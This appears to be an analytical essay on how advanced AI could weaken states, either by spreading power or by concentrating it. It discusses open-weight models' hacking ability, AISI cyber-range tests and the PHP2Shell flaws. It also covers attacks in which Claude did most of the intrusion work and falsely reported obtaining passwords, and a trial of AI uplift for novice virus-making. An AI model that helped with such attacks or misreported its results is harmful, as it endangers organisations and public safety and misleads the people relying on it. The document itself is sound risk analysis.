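# Proliferation and Centralisation of AI Power as Threats to the Nation State

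## Two ways advanced AI could threaten a state

A nation state is a government that claims the sole right to use force over a territory and over a people who regard it as theirs. Nearly everyone lives under one, at least formally, and expects it to settle disputes, collect taxes, maintain roads and protect them from armed groups. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could undermine such a state in two opposite ways. Under proliferation, powerful AI abilities spread to many people, groups, firms and states, some of whom use them to defy a government or do damage it cannot prevent. Under centralisation, AI-based power becomes concentrated in one government, faction, company or country, with few checks on its use, and whoever holds it no longer needs the consent and cooperation that rulers have needed until now. Assessing either danger requires understanding what keeps a state stable and why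 a strong state does not always turn on its own people.

### What holds a state up

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose Munich lecture "Politics as a Vocation" was published in 1919. Hurst (2019), in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, prints an abridged translation. Weber defined states by their characteristic means, physical force, rather than by their purposes. A community is a state if it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. The monopoly is on the right to use force, so a nightclub bouncer or a householder fighting off a burglar can still use it, but only within limits that the state allows. Because the claim must be successful, a government can keep its constitution, flag and embassies and still lose its monopoly if a militia takes over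 a province and nobody drives it out.

Weber also identified three reasons why people obey: tradition, devotion to a particular leader, and a belief that the law is valid and that officials hold office under it. Modern officials mostly rely on the third. Public consent in this sense requires only a general belief that the people giving orders have the right to give them, so it can exist without elections.

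Rulers also need staff and equipment. Weber argued that soldiers, police and clerks obey partly because they accept the ruler's authority and partly for pay and honour, and that the fear of losing these is "the final and decisive basis" of their solidarity with the ruler. In older polities, many such people controlled their own means of war and administration, so kings had to share power with them. The modern state began when monarchs took those means away, and officials now work with weapons, files and money that belong to the state. Staff can still refuse orders, but Weber thought a civil servant's honour lay in carrying out an order conscientiously even when she thought it wrong and had objected in vain. If he was right, the need for staff probably restrains rulers only when an order is outrageous enough, or a ruler weak enough, to break the habit of obedience.

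In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) build on Weber's account and define a state's capacity as its ability to achieve its objectives. In practice, this means a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce its laws and protect people, which depends on officials who are present, equipped and willing to work. People in the Democratic Republic of the Congo joke that Article 15 of all six of their constitutions reads *Débrouillez-vous* (fend for yourself). The Congolese state is absent from large parts of the country, and when Acemoglu and Robinson wrote, rebels and warlords controlled much of the Kivu region in the east.

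To tax people, a state has to know about them. The political scientist James Scott uses the word legibility for how well a state can see and record what people and firms do. Lebanon, for example, has held no census since 1932. Its religious communities divided the offices of state according to their shares of the population in that census, and none of them wants to be visible to a government that a rival community might capture.

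A state can be capable and still treat its people cruelly. In the autumn of 1959, the farmers of Huaidian commune in China harvested 5.955 million kilos of grain, an ordinary amount. The Communist Party had decided to collect 6 million, so its officials took everything. Between that September and the following June, 12,134 people died, a third of the commune, most of them from hunger. A government without clerks, records and obedient local officials could not have seized the grain this way.

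### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson use a graph to show how states come to help or harm their people. The horizontal axis measures the power of society, meaning how well people can organise, act together and constrain those above them through elections, associations, protest or custom. The vertical axis measures the power of the state, in which they include both the capacity of its institutions and the power of political and economic elites. They name the regions of the graph after Leviathan, the sea monster that Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the state. Hobbes, influenced by the English Civil War, thought it better to fear one overwhelming power than to fear everybody. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that states have reduced killing, but argue that life under a state can be as nasty as life without one.

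An Absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services. A Despotic Leviathan is so much stronger than society that nobody can restrain it. It is despotic because ordinary people have no say in how it uses its power, and any cruelty is a symptom of this. A Shackled Leviathan can enforce laws but answers to a society that can protest or vote its leaders out. A Paper Leviathan behaves like a despot but lacks a despot's capacity, mostly because its rulers fear that building effective institutions would lead society to turn against them.

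Shackled states occupy a band running up the middle of the plane, the narrow corridor, where state and society are both strong enough to check each other. A country can easily end up outside it. A government able to disarm gangs has an army, a large bureaucracy and the power to write the law, and could use any of these against the public. The public has to stay organised enough to resist, without splitting into camps that try to destroy each other. Written guarantees help only while people are ready to enforce them. James Madison and his allies left many basic rights out of the US Constitution they drafted in 1787. Several state conventions refused to ratify it without such protections, and Madison gave way. Acemoglu and Robinson call this kind of contest between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place. As a government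 takes on more work, citizens have to get better at watching it, and if either side falls too far behind, the country leaves the corridor.

There is no corridor at the bottom left of the plane, where state and society are both weak. The Tiv of Nigeria kept anyone from growing too powerful by accusing rising men of witchcraft, and in 1939 they accused chiefs whom the British had appointed. But this custom did little to control a ruler already in place, so the Tiv's only real options were no state or an unrestrained one.

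Outside the corridor, an imbalance tends to grow, because a despotic government uses its strength to weaken society further. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that despots still end up with less capacity than shackled states. To collect accurate statistics or root out corruption, a government needs people to report truthfully, and people who distrust it withhold information. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called the country's GDP figures "man-made and unreliable" and suggested looking at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. The claim about capacity may be the part of the theory most vulnerable to AI, because it assumes that rulers need information only willing people can supply, and good enough automated surveillance would weaken that assumption.

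### Twelve countries scored from 0 to 10

Acemoglu and Robinson's drawing of the plane has a few labels (the United States and Britain, China, the Tiv) but no scale. In July, Songhori (2026) tried to supply the numbers in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, using the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. Songhori gave four models a written scale from 0 to 10 for each axis. On the state axis, 0 to 2 meant a collapsed or nonexistent state, 3 to 4 a weak one dependent on local powerbrokers, and 9 to 10 one that reached into almost all of society. For each decade of a country's history, a model listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society, then scored both with its earlier scores in view. Scoring twelve countries with four models cost about $15.

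The scores below come from Claude Opus 4.8, which Songhori used as the reference model, and describe each country in 2020.

| Country | Society | State | Type that Songhori expected | Description in Acemoglu and Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 3.2 | 3.2 | Absent | A state missing from much of its territory |
| Lebanon | 4.8 | 1.9 | Paper | Absent Leviathan |
| India | 8.0 | 8.5 | Shackled | A fragmented society and a state that "lacks capacity" |

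Congo is near the bottom left, weak on both axes. Lebanon has a stronger society and an even weaker state, which fits a country where the communities provide health care and electricity and the Shia movement Hezbollah keeps its own army. The disagreement over Lebanon's label matters little, because Songhori separates paper from absent states by whether the formal institutions exist, not by where they fall on the plane. India's scores of 8.0 and 8.5 are a bigger problem because they are hard to reconcile with the book. Songhori reports that the model placed India where the book does, but Acemoglu and Robinson describe a society too divided by caste to hold the state to account, and a state that struggles to get things done.

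The four models also had trouble with India. Their agreement on when its state had gained or lost power was only 0.16, compared with 0.68 for all the countries together, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Songhori also compared the reference model's scores with V-Dem, a large project in which experts rate political conditions in each country. In most countries, the two sets of figures showed little relation on changes in state power from one period to the next. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the series move together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (they move in opposite directions), was 0.04 for France, 0.07 for Britain, −0.21 for Congo and −0.33 for Lebanon. It was 0.54 for India, based on eight periods of data. The weak agreement is partly due to a difference in what the two measures cover. V-Dem's covers only authority over territory, which hardly changes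 once a government controls its land, whereas Songhori's scale also includes taxation and administration. Even closer agreement would have been weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because V-Dem's ratings were probably in the models' training data. The scores are therefore useful for showing what a position on the plane looks like, but much too unreliable to establish how far AI, or anything else, has moved a country across it.

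### Proliferation and centralisation on the plane

Advanced AI could move a country with a strong state and a strong society, near India's point in the model, in either of two directions. Proliferation gives non-state actors, such as individuals, companies, militias and criminal groups, more power relative to the state. As they gain power, the state loses some of its hold on force, revenue or law, and the country moves down the plane towards Lebanon. Centralisation frees rulers from society. It moves the country up, because AI adds to what its rulers can do, and to the left, because people lose the means to refuse them. Songhori's models show a path of roughly this shape for Iran, though AI played no part there. A mobilised society brought down the Shah in 1979, and over the next decade the revolutionary state's score rose above 8 while society's score fell sharply.

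Relative power matters in both cases. A police force with better software still loses ground to thieves whose software improves faster.

Some spread or concentration of AI is harmless, and some is helpful. In early Greece, bronze weapons were so expensive that they belonged to the elite. Iron was cheap enough to arm ordinary citizens, which Acemoglu and Robinson count among the reasons Athenians could hold their elites in check. AI that helped people read a ministry's accounts or organise against a corrupt governor might have a similar effect today. Similarly, a government that uses AI to run its hospitals better gains capacity without escaping anyone's control. The spread of AI becomes harmful when it leaves the state unable to keep order and enforce the law, as does its concentration when the public loses the ability to say no.

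### What the plane leaves out

Armed groups stand outside the state but are not part of civil society. In Syria, people came out in 2011 to protest against Bashar al-Assad's government, and civil war followed. As the army and police withdrew from much of the country, armed groups moved in, and by 2014 the Islamic State held the city of Raqqa. The protesters gained very little of the great deal of power that the Syrian state lost. AI that strengthened a militia or a gang of extortionists would likewise push a state down the plane without moving society to the right. It could well move society left, since frightened people organise less.

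Companies are also hard to place. Acemoglu and Robinson put economic elites on the vertical axis with the state, but a firm that builds advanced AI may supply a government one year and oppose it the next. Such a firm can contribute to either threat, spreading capability if it sells its models to any buyer, or concentrating capability if it keeps the strongest models for itself or one favoured customer.

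Acemoglu and Robinson concede that leaving out conflict within society is "a huge simplification", and say the same of conflict within the elite. The second omission matters for centralisation, because a faction that used AI to take over a government would have to beat other members of the elite before it faced the public. Representing a state as a single point also hides unevenness within it. They describe an American state that has grown powerful in national security, with too little monitoring, but remains poor at protecting its citizens from violence. AI could therefore make a government better at watching people and worse at protecting them from criminals at the same time.

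States also threaten one another, which the plane does not show because it plots each country separately. A country can keep state and society in balance and still lose its territory, or its freedom to decide anything important, to a foreign power with much better AI. For the losing country, this is a failure of the monopoly of force, and civic vigilance at home would not prevent it.

### How the two threats came to be paired

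Concern about both anarchy and dictatorship predates today's AI models. Acemoglu and Robinson open their book with the journalist Robert Kaplan's 1994 forecast of spreading anarchy and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 warning that AI was bringing "digital dictatorships". They expected neither to prevail everywhere, because countries that start from different balances of power tend to diverge.

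*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, connects the two threats. Its argument rests on the "grand bargain" of the nation state. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the state gets central control of law enforcement and military power, and in exchange it keeps the peace and makes prosperity possible. AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, put this bargain at risk because they are cheap. Factories, aircraft carriers and nuclear plants were for governments and the rich, but the new tools will reach almost everyone, spreading "power itself". A state breaks the bargain if it can no longer keep the peace, or if it tries to do so by watching everybody. Bhaskar and Suleyman see the world caught between a surveillance state that suppresses risk at the expense of freedom and a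 catastrophe caused by unchecked development. They accept that each disaster they describe may be unlikely, and base their case on how bad it would be.

Their book treats the spread and concentration of power as compatible. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels cites its example of the internet, where anyone can build a website but there is only one Google, and where social media produced "a few giants and a million tribes". If AI follows that pattern, its use will spread while control over it narrows, and a government could face both threats together. Gardels adds that any remedy is difficult because technologies this widely distributed erode the legitimacy of whoever tries to control them. A reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, takes Suleyman's answer to be a stronger nation state. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, that answer is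 incomplete, because new state powers are safe only if society's control over the state grows with them.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push a free society from the corridor towards either a Despotic or an Absent Leviathan. In their account, AGI could lead to despotism by improving surveillance and control, or to an absent state by weakening the state's legitimacy as non-state actors grow more capable. They trace both effects through the daily work of public agencies, and regard free institutions as an equilibrium that depends partly on technology and may not last. Yet a case they cite suggests that adopting AI does not by itself make a state more powerful. One government's fraud-detection system identified sham companies, and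 inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, separates the two threats most sharply. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027, with some 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. His list distinguishes "misuse for destruction", by terrorists and other rogue actors who want to do damage, from "misuse for seizing power", by a dictator or rogue company that already has power and wants to dominate. Another item, AI systems pursuing hostile aims of their own, belongs to neither threat, since no person or government would be in charge. Amodei says he is making no claim about how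 likely any of this is. The distinction is still useful because the people involved want different things. Reserving the strongest models for governments and a few trusted firms would hinder a terrorist cell but suit a government that hoped to rule alone.

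## Hacking ability in freely downloadable models

An AI ability spreads most directly when a developer publishes the model that has it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights on servers they control. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and alter them.

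Hacking ability matters to a state because tax offices, payment systems and power companies run much the same software as everyone else. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful case because its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, tried to weaken the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, and gave figures for the result. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

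### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model that already handles text to carry out tasks. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during that training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised on. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

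Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies, with the software's protections switched on. The published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

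The new training added about 57 points to K3's score, and removing the security data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. Some security material may have slipped past the filter, but more likely, writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) is mostly programming, so a model that learns to program well picks up most of the skill anyway. If that is right, developers cannot keep a strong coding model from being good at hacking by filtering its training data.

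The test covers only one stage of an attack, and it gives the model hints that point towards flaws other people have already found. A real intruder also has to get into a network, find the machines that matter and avoid detection, and the 81% score doesn't measure the ability to do any of these.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so publishing it would not extend what the best AI could do. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders cannot check a comparison made on an internal test. DeepSeek's higher score supports part of Moonshot's defence, because a would-be attacker had another capable model to download. But every developer that publishes second can make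 the same argument, and the hacking ability of downloadable models keeps rising.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban customers, tighten its safeguards when someone finds a way round them, or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. People copy the weights, pass them on and run them where nobody else can see. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. If a court ordered Moonshot to delete the files from its website, existing copies would still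 work. Proposals to restrict the release of weights are based on the fact that it can't be reversed.

The loss of control also makes these models attractive. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to a technology company, and no provider can change or discontinue it. Foreign governments have a further reason to use them, because no government can cut off an agency that has its own copy of K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, its tightly controlled model with strong hacking skills.

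Hosting companies are the one weak check that remains on who can use K3.1 Pro. With nearly 3 trillion parameters, the model is far too large for a home computer, so most people who want it will have to rent machines or buy access from a hosting company, which could turn them away. This check doesn't apply to models small enough to run at home.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk that would take years to reverse. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. These proposals address dependence on a rival country's technology rather than misuse. A rule for federal contractors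 would not stop a criminal abroad from running a downloaded copy, and that criminal could download a better American open model too.

### How many months behind

AISI estimates the lag by matching an open model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. It tests models on 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that call for ten years' experience in security. It also tests them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

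| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months |

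Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably fairer. AISI uses its own tasks, which partly protects its results from this problem.

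The hacking ability of freely available models rises quickly even if they stay a steady distance behind the frontier, because the frontier itself is moving fast. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor matched one of the models that the US government had thought dangerous enough to restrict.

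In that December test, K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, which is too few tries to show which model is better. Neither broke into the hardest range, though two newer OpenAI models had. The networks had no human defenders, and AISI said its results do not necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. However, K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42. Martin also cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

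### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

The maintainers had known of one of the flaws since an outside audit alerted them to it in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that they could not agree what to do. Each possible fix risked breaking existing websites or required changes to many add-ons written by other people. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

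AI helped turn a tolerated PHP bug into an emergency. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, under which the security firm Calif began an audit. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, told Barnes (2026) in the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting and already had a working demonstration of an attack. Greig dates the alarm to August.

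Those who found the flaws and the maintainers kept them secret while they prepared fixes, which is normal practice. But somebody leaked the flaws a day before the planned announcement, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out on 21 October. That day, many operators struggled to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

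Most of the attacks failed. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch monitoring laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the intruders got in.

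Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted to what some called "Black October". The low number of victims does not show whether it did, because the alarm itself led people to install fixes and take servers down. Attackers also struggled to build an exploit that worked reliably on many different servers, but this may change. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly has one that works on ordinary configurations and has not released it.

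### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The offence-defence balance is how much it costs to attack compared with defending against the attack. AI lowers both costs in software, since intruders and the people who maintain a program can use it to find the same flaws. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find a way into WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. Brokers who deal in such flaws would have paid far more, but the researchers were on the defenders' side.

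Defenders have two advantages over attackers. They can check code before they publish it, and responsible developers can often get the strongest closed models months before anyone can download an equally capable one. For this reason, AISI describes this lag as preparation time. If maintainers used those months to fix the flaws that the next open-weight model would find, wide access to that model would do much less harm.

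After someone finds a flaw, however, people must still decide on a fix, publish it and get it installed on every affected machine. AI did little to help with the maintainers' two years of disagreement, or to help an operator who did not know what was on the server. Publishing a fix also gives attackers a chance to act before it is installed, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the weakness was. Epoch AI tried this with Firefox in October 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

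The balance therefore depends heavily on how long each organisation takes to install a fix. When writing an exploit took a skilled person several weeks, an office that updated its servers once a month was fairly safe. If an attacker needs only a day, the same office is exposed for most of the month. Firefox can update itself, while a PHP fix takes longer to reach the machines that need it. The remedy is mostly administrative and involves keeping a list of what software runs where and paying someone to maintain it. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation drew a similar lesson about its own delay, which it called "a structural failure", and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

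### Attacks by criminals and by states

Much of the best public evidence of AI-assisted attacks comes from developers who caught customers misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Work on this scale would once have needed a team, but Claude helped the criminal break in, choose what to take and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

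That November, Anthropic described a hacking campaign by a group it judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

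Both groups used a closed model, so Anthropic was able to notice them and close their accounts. Moonshot would have no way to notice a gang running K3.1 Pro on rented machines. Victims seldom know what tools an intruder used, so the public record probably undercounts attacks with open-weight models, and the undercount will grow as these models improve. Some victims do blame AI, as the American Bar Association did in December 2026 when it attributed an outage that had kept its website down for ten days to "AI-powered malicious activity".

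Most of this harms organisations rather than the state. When a firm loses its customer records, the firm and its customers suffer, but the government can still collect taxes and enforce the law. Attacks that do harm the state predate today's AI. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2022, a ransomware gang called Conti disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Neither campaign that Anthropic described did this kind of damage. PHP2Shell did interrupt some public services, but mainly because governments switched off their own websites.

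### Do states or small groups gain more?

A state can do more with AI hacking tools than a gang can. It employs skilled people who can correct a model's errors, it has intelligence about its targets, and it can wait for months inside a network before acting. It can also influence who gets the best models, as the US order on Mythos shows. Only closed models have completed the hardest of AISI's ranges, and anything governments can obtain privately from developers is likely to be more capable still. For an operation like the one in Ukraine, these advantages probably matter more than access to a cheap model.

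Small groups gain more than governments do, relative to where they started. A government with a thousand trained hackers gets more work out of them, but a criminal working alone gets something close to a team. Criminals can also choose their victims. An intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's files must defeat that ministry's defences, while an extortionist can try thousands of organisations and attack whichever has fallen behind on its updates. Many real networks have nobody watching them, and criminals can seek these out, so the lack of defenders in AISI's simulated networks is a less reassuring limitation than it first appears.

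The obstacles that hold small groups back are largely non-technical. They have to collect ransoms without revealing who they are, and an attack on a power grid would bring police and armies after them for little profit. These obstacles matter much less to groups that want disruption for its own sake or have a foreign government's protection.

The advantage that large powers hold over gangs is only partly reassuring for the nation state. The United States and China can defend themselves well and retaliate. A country with a small budget and a few overworked technicians faces foreign intelligence services and extortionists at once, and cheap AI helps both. Such a country can download the same models to check its own systems, but it still needs people to install the repairs. Costa Rica was a stable democracy with a functioning tax office when an ordinary criminal gang took that office's systems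 down for weeks in 2022.

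## AI help for novices seeking biological weapons

Amodei worries more about biology than about any other destructive use of AI, for two reasons. The first is that a contagious disease can kill millions and keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it, whereas a ransomware attack can shut down a tax office but seldom kills anyone. The second is that defence is hard, because tests, vaccines and treatment have to reach a whole population while the disease is already moving through it.

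### Motive and ability

The argument goes back to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials, secret information and large facilities, so in practice only governments could do it. Joy predicted that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology would require none of these and would enable individuals and small groups to cause mass destruction.

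Amodei rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology but builds on his central point. Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can carry out a shooting but lacks the skill and discipline for anything larger. AI could give the loner a virologist's ability without the years of training that tend to select for stable people.

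Some terrorists have had scientific training. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician, and Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, was a biodefence researcher. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a virologist, Seiichi Endo. None of them used a contagious agent, though Aum tried to get one. Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* reports that Endo joined the sect in 1987 and that it apparently failed to obtain the Ebola virus. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the magazine that he could hardly imagine someone with Endo's training being unable to assemble an influenza virus today. If Esvelt is right, trained virologists can already make a contagious agent, and AI might change how many other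 people can.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that able people rarely want to do harm. Amodei answers that if attacks are difficult, only capable people will succeed and become known. Crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people use a capable AI model and that one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause mass death. If one person in 10,000 is able to do it, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01. If AI raises the share of able people to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 1, and the chance that at least one such person exists rises from about 1% to about 63%.

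The calculation assumes that people willing to attack are as likely as anyone else to be able to. Amodei thinks they are less likely to be able, at least for now. If so, 0.01 is too high and AI makes an even bigger difference than calculated. The calculation also assumes that no safeguard stops the people who want help, that the number with the motive stays the same, and that everyone acts alone, although a sect can pool its members' skills. It counts people who could attack rather than attacks, and some of those people would never try, while others would fail or be caught.

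The result depends mostly on the hundredfold rise in ability. If AI only tripled the share of able people, the expected number would go from 0.01 to 0.03, which is still small. The most useful thing to measure is therefore uplift, meaning the extra chance of success that AI gives someone compared with the other tools they have.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public attempt to measure how much AI could help novices seeking biological weapons took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects and a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to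 use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

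The main test was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. AI clearly seemed to help with only one task, growing cells. The AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner, and its higher success rate was statistically significant among people who attended regularly, though not quite among all participants. The AI group also generally got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

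Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The model's 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI modestly hindered people, to 2.62.

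An uplift of 1.4 would barely change the illustrative sum. It could matter more over a long project, because small gains multiply. If AI made each of ten successive stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be almost 29 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed little sign of this, since the estimated uplift for the three core tasks was only 1.32, but a real project would involve far more than three tasks.

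### Tacit skill and better models

Sceptics have long argued that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising and can't easily get from text. The trial partly supports them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI group became somewhat less confident in the models, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

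Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. Assembling DNA gave people more trouble, and there the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These are factual errors, and a better model should make fewer of them. This is probably the main reason not to apply the result to the models of late 2026.

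Amodei replies to the sceptics that the danger lies more in interactive help than in information. He compares this help to technical support, with a model guiding an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months and solving problems as they come up. Hong and colleagues tested almost exactly that for eight weeks, and the help was not good enough. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since models, interfaces and people's skill at using them are all improving. Novices might also do better with a year than with eight weeks.

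In other ways the trial was easier than making a real weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and nobody was trying to stop them. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a single project. A novice attacker would have to build or borrow a laboratory and keep the work secret, and the trial did not test whether AI helps with either.

### Anthropic's estimate and its thresholds

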